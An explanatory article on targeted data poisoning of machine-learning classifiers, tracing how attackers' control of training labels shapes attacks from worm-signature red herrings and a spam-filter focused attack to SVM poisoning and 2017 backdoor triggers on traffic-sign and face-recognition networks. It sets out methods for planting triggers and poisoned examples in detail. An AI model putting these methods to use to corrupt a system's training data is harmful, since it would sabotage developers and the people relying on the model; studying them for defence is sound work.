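# Targeted data poisoning attacks and the attacker's need to control training labels

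## What targeted poisoning is and who controls the label

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples, and the developers train on the result without knowing about the changes. In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker wants the model to fail on chosen inputs, called victims, and work normally on everything else. The victims may be one photograph, all inputs of a certain kind, or every input that carries a certain mark. An untargeted attack, also called an availability or indiscriminate attack, lowers the model's overall accuracy.

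Outsiders can tamper with training data because developers collect much of it from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes a passive and an active route. An attacker can put corrupted material on the web and wait for a crawler to collect it, or can send it directly to whoever compiles the data, for instance through a chatbot that learns from its users. The attacker supplies the inputs in both cases, but only sometimes supplies the labels, meaning the answers the model is to learn. Much of the research on targeted poisoning is about what an attacker can do without supplying the labels.

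### Training examples, loss and feature space

In supervised learning, a training example is a pair (x, y). The input x might be a photograph of a road sign, and the label y might be the word "stop". The labeller is whoever or whatever assigns the label, which can be a person, a program, another model, or the author of the web page where the photograph appeared. A classifier takes an input, returns a probability for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest probability.

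Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters θ, so as to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the model's outputs fit the labels. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use in its standard form. For n training examples it is

$$\ell(D,\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the label on file. If that probability is 0.9, the example contributes about 0.1 to the sum; if it is 0.01, the example contributes 4.6. The training program repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way.

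This formula compares the model's output with whatever label the data contain, whether or not that label is correct. If an attacker pairs a photograph of a stop sign with the label "speed limit", the loss on that example stays high until the model gives "speed limit" a high probability for that photograph, and each step of training pushes towards that result. The training program still runs as its developers intended, but on poisoned data. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) formalise this in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* as minimising the loss on $D \cup D_p$, the clean data together with the poisoned examples, instead of on $D$ alone.

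A poisoned example is useful to an attacker because the model generalises from it to other inputs. In a neural network, this happens largely through feature space. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, divides a network into a feature extractor and a classifier. The feature extractor turns the input into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space, and the classifier draws boundaries between classes in that space. Inputs whose points lie close together tend to be assigned to the same class. Two photographs that look quite different to a person can have neighbouring points, and small changes to a photograph's pixels can move its point a long way.

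Developers often download a pretrained feature extractor, leave it unchanged, and train only the classifier on their own data, which is one form of fine-tuning. An attacker who knows the extractor can calculate beforehand where each poisoned example will lie in feature space. When developers train the whole network from scratch, the feature space forms during training and depends partly on the poison, so the attacker has to guess where the examples will lie.

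### Choosing the victims

The narrowest target is a single input, such as one particular photograph of a stop sign that the attacker knows the model will receive. The attacker changes only the training data, not the photograph. Cinà and colleagues point out that the attacker must know the input in advance and should not expect an attack designed for one test input to work on others, even of the same class.

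Jagielski and colleagues proposed a wider target, the subpopulation. The attacker specifies a filter function F that returns 1 for the inputs to attack and 0 for the rest. F might select stop signs photographed at night, or people of a certain age and occupation in a table of incomes. In practice, the attacker can define the subpopulation by a recorded attribute or by a cluster in feature space. The targeted inputs are natural and unaltered, and the attacker has never seen most of them.

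A trigger attack, or backdoor attack, targets every input that contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, such as a small yellow sticker. Gu and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in 2017, using false labels on the poisoned examples. The attacker has to place the pattern in the training data and again on the input during the attack. According to AI 100-2, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) that sets out a common vocabulary for the field, trigger attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. In return, as Han and colleagues observe, the attacker controls a whole region of the input space rather than the one point that a single-input attack controls.

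Trigger attacks also differ in which inputs the pattern should work on. The sticker may make the model classify any road sign as a "speed limit" sign, or it may do so only for stop signs, the source class, without changing how the model classifies other signs that bear the sticker. The target class can vary too. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, distinguishes the traditional design, which has a single target class, from "all-to-all" attacks, in which different poisoned examples get different target labels.

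Jagielski and colleagues measure success with two quantities. Write $f_{\text{clean}}$ for the model trained on $D$ alone and $f_{\text{pois}}$ for the model trained on $D \cup D_p$, and let Pr be the probability over natural inputs x with true label y. Target damage is the rise in the error rate on the chosen victims:

$$\text{Target damage}=\Pr\big[f_{\text{pois}}(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1\big]-\Pr\big[f_{\text{clean}}(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1\big].$$

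Collateral damage is the same difference on everything else:

$$\text{Collateral damage}=\Pr\big[f_{\text{pois}}(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=0\big]-\Pr\big[f_{\text{clean}}(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=0\big].$$

The attacker wants high target damage and near-zero collateral damage. Suppose the victims make up 1% of all inputs, and the poison raises the error rate from 5% to 65% on them and from 5% to 5.1% elsewhere. Target damage is then 0.60 and collateral damage 0.001. The overall error rate rises by 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.7 percentage points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals an availability attack, but it would probably not reveal this targeted attack.

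The type of attack depends on how many inputs the filter F selects. In a single-input attack, F selects one point. Target damage is 1 if the clean model classifies that point correctly and the poisoned model does not, and collateral damage is measured on all other inputs. In an availability attack, F selects the whole domain, so target damage is the increase in the overall error rate and no inputs are left for measuring collateral damage. In a subpopulation attack, F selects a set between these two extremes.

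Trigger attacks need a small adjustment because natural inputs hardly ever contain the trigger, so a filter on natural inputs would select almost nothing. Jagielski and colleagues therefore add the trigger to ordinary inputs and measure target damage on the altered inputs. They measure collateral damage on all natural inputs, unaltered. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses an equivalent notation, in which the victims are the original data distribution with the trigger added.

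Target damage counts any error, but the attacker in a trigger attack normally wants one specific answer, so researchers report the attack success rate. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the probability that the model assigns a test input with the trigger to the target class. Read literally, the paper's formula draws test inputs from every class, including the target class. With ten equally common classes, an accurate, unpoisoned model would therefore score about 10%, so a low success rate is weaker evidence of an attack than it looks. For an attack on one source class, the test inputs come only from that class.

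### Who writes the label

An attacker has the most freedom when they control both the input and the label. If they use it to give poisoned examples false labels, the attack is called a dirty-label attack. In the targeted version, as NIST describes it, the attacker inserts several examples with the target label, and the model learns the wrong answer. Some real systems allow this much control. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data, Goldblum and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an attacker controls both the inputs and the labels on a device. Cinà and colleagues mention a cruder case, in which extremists submitted images of portable ovens on wheels to Google's image search under the label "Jewish baby strollers". But anyone who looks at a dirty-label example can see the mismatch. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on trigger design, makes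 this point about images whose content no longer fits their label.

Often the attacker supplies only the input, and an honest labeller assigns the label. In NIST's example of malware detection, attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, but anti-virus signatures or other outside methods determine whether the files are labelled "malicious" or "benign". In other settings, human experts check the labels. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example carries the label that an honest labeller would give it.

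An attacker who cannot assign labels can still influence them by choosing what to submit. An attacker who wants an image labelled "speed limit" can submit a picture of a speed-limit sign, and the labeller will give it that label. But the attacker cannot attach "speed limit" to an image that looks like a stop sign.

Definitions of a clean-label attack vary slightly. Abbasi and colleagues require the label to equal the original one. Han and colleagues also keep the original label, and allow the attacker only a small change to each pixel or a small patch on the image. NIST defines it as an attack in which the attacker does not control the label. These definitions usually cover the same examples, but they can differ. An attacker with full access to a dataset may keep the true labels merely to avoid notice, and an experimenter may keep the old label on an image so distorted that a new labeller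 would call it something else. To judge whether an attack works without control of the labels, the relevant test is what label a labeller would give the altered input, since in a real data pipeline the labeller never sees the original.

An attacker, such as a dishonest annotator, may also be able to change labels but not inputs. This is a label-only attack. Researchers use the common term "label flipping" more loosely. NIST's glossary limits it to attackers who can only change labels, but Jagielski and colleagues apply it to a method in which the attacker takes fresh inputs from their own collection, gives them a false label and adds them to the training set. That method is a dirty-label attack because the attacker controls both the inputs and the labels.

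Some training data has no separate labels. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns or clusters in unlabelled inputs, and semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a much larger unlabelled one. NIST cites poisoning attacks on both, including attacks on malware clustering and targeted attacks that poison only the unlabelled part of a semi-supervised dataset. An attacker who poisons unlabelled data does not have to get past an honest labeller, but also cannot write the desired answer into a label and must get the learning algorithm to infer it. Language models learn from raw text by predicting parts of it from other parts, so the author of a passage supplies both the input and the answer, even though developers call such data unlabelled.

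The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 makes room for limits on label control in its account of what attackers can do. For predictive models, as distinct from generative ones, it lists six capabilities:

- control of training data
- control of the model
- control of test data
- control of source code
- the ability to query the model
- a "label limit"

The last entry, the label limit, is a restriction on the attacker, unlike the other five, which are powers. NIST defines it for supervised learning as the attacker's lack of control over the labels of training examples. Clean-label poisoning is therefore control of training data subject to the label limit, and a clean-label trigger attack also involves control of test data.

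One advantage of this arrangement is that it treats clean labels as a constraint that can apply to an attacker with any goal. NIST cites clean-label versions of availability attacks, single-input attacks and trigger attacks. It calls the clean-label setting realistic, and says that researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in that setting because false labels make the problem too easy. It also reports that trigger attacks typically need more poisoned examples when the labels are true. But NIST's list treats the label limit as either present or absent. It has no entry for an attacker who controls only the labels, and it does not distinguish labellers whose decisions the attacker can easily predict from those whose decisions are uncertain.

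### An example on a line

A simple 3-nearest-neighbour classifier shows what the label contributes. It stores all its training examples and gives a new input the majority label of the three closest. In this example, each input is a position on a line. The target input is at 5.0 and belongs to class A, as do the nearby training examples, at 4.6, 5.3 and 5.5. The attacker wants the classifier to label the target B.

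| What the attacker does | Three nearest to 5.0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.3 (A), 4.6 (A), 5.5 (A) | A, 3 to 0 |
| Adds one point at 4.9 with the false label B | 4.9 (B), 5.3 (A), 4.6 (A) | A, 2 to 1 |
| Adds points at 4.9 and 5.1 with the false label B | 4.9 (B), 5.1 (B), 5.3 (A) | B, 2 to 1 |
| Adds the same two points, but an honest labeller calls them A | 4.9 (A), 5.1 (A), 5.3 (A) | A, 3 to 0 |
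| Adds nothing, but changes the labels at 4.6 and 5.3 to B | 5.3 (B), 4.6 (B), 5.5 (A) | B, 2 to 1 |
| Adds two examples that look like B but lie at 4.9 and 5.1 in feature space | 4.9 (B), 5.1 (B), 5.3 (A) | B, 2 to 1 |

Two false B points are enough to flip the target input's classification, but one is not, because the two nearest A points outvote it. How many other inputs the two false points flip depends on the clean data around them. Here they flip every input to the left of 5.2. Adding an A point at 4.4, too far away to affect the target input, limits the damage to inputs between 4.75 and 5.2. If all inputs in that stretch truly belong to class A, the same two poisoned examples give target damage of 1 whether the filter selects only the point 5.0 or the whole stretch. The first filter gives some collateral damage to neighbouring inputs, and the second gives none. Jagielski and colleagues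 argue that models which decide locally, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, are inherently vulnerable to subpopulation attacks.

The honest labeller defeats the attack because an input at 4.9 looks like an A, so each new point adds a vote for the right answer. This holds only if the labeller and the classifier judge by the same thing, and in the last row of the table they do not. The labeller looks at a picture, sees a B and truthfully writes B, while the classifier compares positions in feature space, where the picture lies at 4.9. Goldblum and colleagues call this technique a feature collision. The attacker starts from a genuine B image and changes it slightly, so that its features move towards those of the target input while its pixels stay close to the original.

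For this to work, both examples must lie within 0.4 of the target input, closer than the second-nearest A point. The attacker may have calculated the positions on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's. If the victim's own network then puts the first example at 4.5 instead of 4.9, class A wins again by two votes to one. Most real networks draw a boundary through feature space instead of counting votes from neighbours, but they depend on the position of the poison in much the same way. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2020 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues in which feature-collision attacks were brittle when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture and training settings.

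## 2006 to 2012: spam filters, worm signatures and support vector machines

Some of the earliest targeted poisoning attacks used only true labels. They came from network security, where defenders train filters on what attackers send, such as worms and spam. The attacker writes most of the content but cannot choose its label, because a worm will be labelled a worm.

### Red herrings in worm signatures

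A computer worm spreads by sending other machines a message that exploits a flaw in their software. In the early 2000s, researchers began to build programs that compare captured worm messages and extract a signature, a set of byte strings that a network filter can use to recognise later copies. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, attacked Polygraph, a signature generator they had published a year earlier. One of Polygraph's learners builds the signature from every string that all captured samples share, and the filter blocks a message only if it contains all of these strings. This should work even against a worm that scrambles most of its content, since every copy must contain the few strings that exploit the flaw.

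In a red-herring attack, the worm's author adds strings that the worm does not need. The captured samples share these strings, so the learner includes them in the signature, and later copies that omit any of them get past the filter. Every captured sample is a real worm, and a labeller who ran it on a monitored server would see it take control. Around the same time, Perdisci and colleagues published an attack that adds specially made harmless traffic to the pool of worm samples. Newsome and colleagues point out that a reliable labeller stops this attack but not red herrings.

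The attack has two versions. In the "dropped" version, every copy at first carries all α spurious strings. Once a signature is out, the author drops one string, and the filter misses every copy until the learner captures a new sample and removes that string from the signature. The author then drops another, and so on α times. In the "randomised" version, which does not require the author to watch for new signatures, each copy carries each spurious string with probability p. After the learner has seen s samples, about $\alpha p^{s}$ of the strings have appeared in all of them and are therefore in the signature. A new copy contains all of those with probability p raised to that number, so the expected share of worms that the filter misses is

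$$F(s)=1-p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}.$$

With 400 spurious strings and p = 0.995, about 242 remain in the signature after 100 samples, and the filter misses 70% of new copies. Newsome and colleagues also built the randomised attack into a real exploit for a web server, and the measured miss rates followed the formula.

To estimate the harm, they modelled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines while the learner monitors 1,000 addresses and distributes each new signature instantly. Between one captured sample and the next, an unfiltered worm has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of infecting each remaining machine. If the learner needs five samples for a correct signature, the worm infects 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. The dropped version with 400 strings keeps the signature useless for 400 samples, by which time the worm has infected 330,000 machines, or 33%. With the randomised version, it infects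 305,000. These results are simulated, but the assumptions favour the defender, since no real network can distribute signatures instantly.

The targeted inputs are all future copies of the worm. The attack causes no collateral damage, because a signature with extra requirements can only match fewer messages. The worm's author needs some control over test inputs, as in the trigger attacks on neural networks that followed in 2017, but here the model fails because a string the signature requires is missing.

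How well the attack works depends heavily on the learner. Hamsa, a rival system that stops adding strings once a signature is specific enough, missed 5% of worms where Polygraph missed 70%. Polygraph's second learner, a naive Bayes classifier, was not vulnerable to red herrings. For each string in a message, it computes the ratio of the string's frequency in worms to its frequency in innocent traffic. It then multiplies these ratios and compares the product with a threshold set using the innocent traffic.

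Against this learner, Newsome and colleagues proposed a "correlated outlier" attack, which also uses true labels. Suppose ten strings occur together in one type of legitimate request that makes up 5% of traffic, and each worm copy carries three of them at random. Each string then appears in 30% of worms and 5% of legitimate messages, a ratio of 6. A legitimate request with all ten scores 6¹⁰, about 60 million. A worm scores only 6³, or 216, multiplied by the ratio for the strings it needs to function. The legitimate request therefore scores higher than the worm unless fewer than about 1 in 280,000 legitimate messages contain those needed strings. When it does, the defender must either block those requests or let every worm through.

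A different pattern-matching learner would not necessarily solve the problem. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) derived lower bounds on how long any such learner must take to reach a correct signature when an adversary supplies the samples.

### The focused attack on a spam filter

Newsome and colleagues suggested that the correlated outlier attack might also work on spam filters, but did not test it on one. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) developed a similar idea and tested it on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that the attacker can write any message body, but not the headers, and that the victim always trains on the attacker's mail as spam. This label is true, because the messages are unwanted mail. They presented the spam label as a restriction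 on the attacker, and noted that attack mail labelled as legitimate could allow stronger attacks that get spam into the inbox.

The focused attack aims to make the filter block one legitimate message the victim expects. In the paper's example, a dishonest contractor wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. Training on this spam makes the filter treat those words as signs of spam. Nelson and colleagues call this a "targeted availability" attack. They use "availability" to mean the blocking of legitimate mail, whereas later writers use the word for attacks on overall accuracy.

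SpamBayes starts from a raw score for each word w. Let $r_S(w)$ be the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $r_H(w)$ the share of legitimate messages that do. The score is

$$P_S(w)=\frac{r_S(w)}{r_S(w)+r_H(w)},$$

which is 0 for a word that occurs only in legitimate mail, 1 for a word that occurs only in spam, and 0.5 for a word equally common in both. SpamBayes then moves the scores of rare words towards a default value and combines the most telling words with a statistical test. A simplified filter can take the plain average of a message's word scores and block the message if the average is above 0.5.

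Suppose this filter has trained on 500 legitimate and 500 spam messages, and the expected bid contains five words. The attacker guesses three of them ("tender", "valves" and "Norwood", the competitor's name) and puts all three in every attack message.

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | Score before | After 10 attack messages | After 50 attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
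| tender (guessed) | 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| valves (guessed) | 9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Norwood (guessed) | 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| delivery | 40 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| regards | 150 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Average for the bid | | | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The filter blocks the bid after fifty attack messages, but not after ten. The guessed words are rare in the training data, so a few dozen messages change their scores substantially. The scores of the other two words fall slightly because the extra spam does not contain them. A legitimate message without "tender", "valves" or "Norwood" is therefore no more likely to be blocked than before. If the victim had filed the fifty messages as legitimate, the guessed words' spam scores would have fallen and the attack would have failed. The attacker needs the messages to be labelled "spam", and an honest labeller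 would label them that way.

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 5,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails. They chose 20 legitimate messages at random as targets and attacked each one separately. To model partial knowledge, they had the attacker guess each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages, equal to 6% of the original training set (the paper gives 16%, apparently by mistake), an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the verdict on 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker kept 90% of the targets out of the inbox. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the attack changed the verdict on 32% of the targets. These percentages include targets that the filter marked "unsure" as well as those it marked as spam, and they are rough because there were only 20 targets.

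The same paper describes an untargeted version, the dictionary attack, in which each message contains tens of thousands of common words. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues detected this attack by training small filters with and without each suspect message and comparing how many legitimate messages they misclassified. In a preliminary test, the method caught every dictionary message and raised no false alarms. It failed against the focused attack because that attack targets a message that has not yet arrived, so the message is not among those used for the check.

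The assumption about labels is realistic, but it relies on the victim's habits. The attack works if the victim retrains on all incoming mail, or marks the attacker's messages as spam by hand. Newsome and colleagues had noticed that if spam contains the vocabulary of a job-offer letter, a careful user may hesitate to mark it as spam, for fear of losing a real offer later.

### Support vector machines and the two-level problem

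Researchers then turned to attackers who could set labels. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier of the time, separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The boundary's position depends only on the support vectors, which are the training points on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov examined how well SVMs withstand attacks that change only the training labels.

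A year later, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, let the attacker design the input as well. The attacker adds one point $x_c$ with a label $y_c$ that they may choose freely but then keep fixed, and looks for the position of $x_c$ that does the most damage to the retrained SVM. This is a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem. With $\ell$ for the victim's training loss, D for the clean data and $D_p$ for the poison, its general form is

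$$\min_{D_p\in\mathcal C} A(\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\ell(D\cup D_p,\theta).$$

The inner problem, on the right, is the victim's training, which finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that best fit the clean and poisoned data together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses poison from a permitted set $\mathcal C$ to minimise the attacker's loss A on the trained model. For an attack on a single target input $x_t$, Goldblum and colleagues define A as the model's loss on $x_t$ when paired with the class the attacker wants. Changing only A gives an untargeted attack, such as that of Biggio and colleagues, who maximised the loss on a whole validation set.

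The problem is hard because each candidate poison gives a different trained model, so a naive search would retrain the model for every candidate. Nelson and colleagues had already solved one case, the SpamBayes filter, in 2008. SpamBayes trains by counting words, so a formula gives the effect of an attack message. The words' scores do not interact, and raising any of them never lowers the target message's spam score, so the best attack message contains every word of the target.

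SVMs have no such shortcut, but their optimal solution satisfies known equations. Biggio and colleagues differentiated these equations to find how the boundary moves when a poisoned point moves slightly. Their algorithm copies a point from one class, flips its label, moves it a small step in the direction that most increases the validation loss, updates the SVM, and repeats until the gain is negligible. The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the same training points remain support vectors.

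Biggio and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The algorithm starts from a randomly chosen image with a flipped label, so the error at the first step is a baseline for plain label flipping. The optimised image raised the error considerably more. They also ran the attack many times with more poisoned points. The error rose steadily as they added points but varied widely between runs, which they attribute to the small datasets. Later researchers kept label flipping as a baseline, including a version for subpopulation attacks that flips labels only within one group of inputs.

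Letting the attacker choose the label simplified the mathematics. It made $y_c$ a constant, so the attacker only had to search over positions of $x_c$, where gradients are available. With an honest labeller, the label depends on what the altered image looks like, so it can switch suddenly from one class to the other, and no formula describes when. The spam attack avoids this difficulty because the labeller calls all of the attacker's mail spam, whatever words it contains.

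The second advantage of a wrong label is that it gives the attack a useful starting point. In the formula of Biggio and colleagues, the gradient is multiplied by the weight $\alpha_c$ that the SVM gives to the poisoned point, which is zero for any point that is not a support vector. A typical, correctly labelled 7 lies well inside its own class and has a weight of zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attacker cannot use it to decide which way to move the point. The same image labelled "1" lies on the wrong side of the boundary and affects the SVM from the start.

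The experiments were also easier to run, because the researchers could change a label in a standard dataset without asking anyone what the altered image looked like. In one case, the algorithm made the lower part of a 7 look more like a 1, the class given by its false label. But the objective did not require the image to look like a 1, and the paper does not report whether a person would have called it one.

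Biggio and colleagues describe the need to control labels as an important practical limitation of their method. In their example, a spam filter learns from its users' decisions, so an attacker can send any message but cannot guarantee its label. They leave to future work the problem of finding poison that an honest labeller would give the label the attack needs. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the same algorithm, which still starts from a copied point with a flipped label.

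The focused attack on SpamBayes targeted a single message in 2008, using true labels. Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2017 attack on SVMs as the first work on targeted poisoning rather than a general loss of accuracy. That may be true of attacks that solve the two-level problem for SVMs, but it overlooks the SpamBayes attack.

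## 2017: triggers planted with false labels

In 2017, two research groups planted triggers in neural networks by giving training images false labels. Their method is much simpler than Biggio and colleagues' earlier attack on SVMs, because the attacker does not have to calculate how the poison will change the trained model. The attacker copies a pattern onto some images, labels them as the target class and adds them to the training set. The network then learns to link the pattern to that class.

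### A dishonest contractor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and then checks its accuracy on test images the company has never seen. A dishonest company wants the network to pass this check but fail when the trigger is present. The company controls the whole training process and could even set the network's parameters by hand. Gu and colleagues relied mainly on poisoned data, although in some runs they also had to change the training settings.

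The researchers first attacked a network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original image. They added the trigger to copies of randomly chosen training images and gave the copies false labels. In one version, they labeled copies of one digit as another, and they tried all 90 pairs. They report the amount of poison only as a share of the training set. The attack still worked at 10%, or roughly 6,000 images in a set of 60,000. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on clean images.

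Their second dataset had 8,612 images of US traffic signs, classed as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. After training on stop signs that carried a trigger and a false "speed limit" label, the network misclassified over 90% of stop signs with that trigger. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified their photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

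Average accuracy on clean signs fell by less than three percentage points, but the loss was larger in the target class. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop.

The traffic-sign networks had groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. These neurons still responded to the trigger after Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers on clean Swedish signs. The trigger then lowered accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%. In a network built from a clean US model, it lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

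### An attacker who can only add data

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor its training data and can only add a few labelled examples. The attacker could be a dishonest member of a company's data-collection team who wants the door's face-recognition system to mistake him for a colleague with access to more rooms. The paper's dataset contained about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

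The smallest attack used no pattern and was close to a single-input attack. The attacker made five copies of one face photograph, each with slight random noise, and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the network gave that name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies.

To plant a pattern that works on any face, Chen and colleagues blended a pattern k into a face image x:

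$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

A small α makes the pattern faint. The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training data, which somebody might inspect, and a stronger one in the attack. With 115 poisoned images at α = 0.2, a random-noise pattern worked on 97% of faces when the attack used α = 0.5, but on only 54% when it used α = 0.2. In another version, the pattern was a pair of glasses that covered part of the face.

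| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy (unpoisoned model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues: one digit to another, single pixel | given only as a share | at least 99.9% | at most 0.17 points lower (99.5%) |
| Stop sign to speed limit, yellow square | not given | 90.3% | 89.3% (90.0%) |
| Stop sign to speed limit, bomb | not given | 94.2% | 87.1% (90.0%) |
| Stop sign to speed limit, flower | not given | 93.7% | 90.2% (90.0%) |
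| Chen and colleagues: one photograph with noise | 5 | 100% | 97.5–97.9% (97.8%) |
| Blended random pattern | 115 | 97.4% | 97.8% (97.8%) |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 57 | about 90% | 97.5–98.0% (97.8%) |

Other glasses did not set off the trigger. Some patterns worked much better than others. When the glasses were faint in the training images and solid in the attack, 57 poisoned images made the attack work on over 90% of faces with purple sunglasses, but on only 7% with large black-framed glasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face. *Mithridates* (2023), a study of how training pipelines resist triggers, also reports that smaller patterns are harder to learn.

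Real glasses were less reliable triggers than glasses edited into images. Chen and colleagues photographed five people wearing real glasses and tested each person on a network trained without that person's photographs. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, the attack always worked for two of the five. For the others, it sometimes failed even with 200 poisoned images.

They also attacked a network whose earlier layers had been pretrained on clean faces and stayed fixed, so that the poison affected only the last layer. Five noisy copies of one photograph were still enough. The attack needed 11 poisoned images with the random pattern and 1,154 with a blended Hello Kitty cartoon. The attacker did not have to calculate where any of these images would lie in feature space.

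### Why the false label makes the trigger easy to learn

If an attacker adds a sticker to a photographed stop sign and labels the image "speed limit", the sign's shape, colour and lettering are still strong evidence of a stop sign, so the network cannot use them to predict the false label. Only the sticker distinguishes the image from the stop signs labelled "stop".

A small model shows how training strengthens the link. Suppose the network computes its probability for "speed limit" as

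$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+w)}},$$

where a is the evidence from the sign itself and w is the weight on the sticker, which starts at zero. For an ordinary stop sign, let a be −4.6, so that p is 0.01. For a speed-limit sign, let a be +4.6, so that p is 0.99. When an example has the sticker and the label "speed limit", the gradient of the cross-entropy loss raises w in proportion to 1 − p.

On the stop sign with the false label, this push is 0.99 at the start. On a speed-limit sign with the sticker and its true label, it is 0.01, because the network already predicts that label without the sticker. For the attack to work on stop signs, w must exceed 4.6. If nothing else in the model changes, w needs more than 1,700 times as many small steps to reach that value with true labels as with false ones. The difference is so large because the push from the correctly labelled example shrinks further as w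 grows.

Training could also reduce the loss on the false example by making stop-sign features count toward "speed limit", but that would raise the loss on every clean stop sign. Increasing the weight on the sticker does not raise the loss on clean images, since none of them contains the sticker.

In real training, unlike in this model, the evidence from the sign is not fixed. A network that starts from scratch has not yet learned what signs look like, so a sticker on correctly labelled images can gain some weight early on. But the principle agrees with what researchers found when they tried attacks without false labels. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) starts from the observation that poisoned inputs must be hard to classify without the trigger. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) similarly explains that dirty-label attacks are strong because the poisoned images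 come from other classes and share few features with the target class, so the network relies on the trigger. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023), two triggers designed for false labels had little effect on correctly labelled images, even when the experimenters put them on 80% of the target class.

### Which inputs the trigger works on

An attacker who wants the trigger to work on every class puts it on images from many classes and gives them all the target label. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested how many classes this takes, using a dataset of traffic signs. With 200 poisoned images from a single class, the trigger worked on 99.6% of images from that class and 54.6% of images from all classes. With 200 from each of ten classes, it worked on 95.8% of images from all classes. The variety of classes mattered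 more than the number of images, since 2,000 poisoned images from one class raised the overall rate to only 67.1%.

This spillover is a problem for an attacker who wants the trigger to work only on one source class. A network trained on stop signs with a sticker and the label "speed limit" could learn to classify any sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, rather than only stop signs. If no other sign in the training data has a sticker, both rules fit the data equally well, and the first is simpler. Gu and colleagues relabelled only stop signs in their main traffic-sign attack, but they do not report how the network classified other signs with the sticker.

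To keep the network from giving every image with the trigger the attacker's chosen label, the attacker adds cover examples, which are images from other classes with the trigger and their true labels. A network that classifies every sign with a sticker as "speed limit" has a high loss on a warning sign with a sticker and the label "warning", so training must make the sticker's effect depend on the rest of the image. Tang and colleagues used training data with 2% poisoned images from the source class and 0.1% cover examples. The trigger then worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes.

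Cover examples do not require control of the labels. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), the trigger is a pair of sunglasses meant to make a face-recognition system mistake person A for person D. A photograph of person B in the same sunglasses, labelled as person B, is a cover example and would not look suspicious. The attacker still needs false labels for the photographs of person A, or some way to disguise those photographs.

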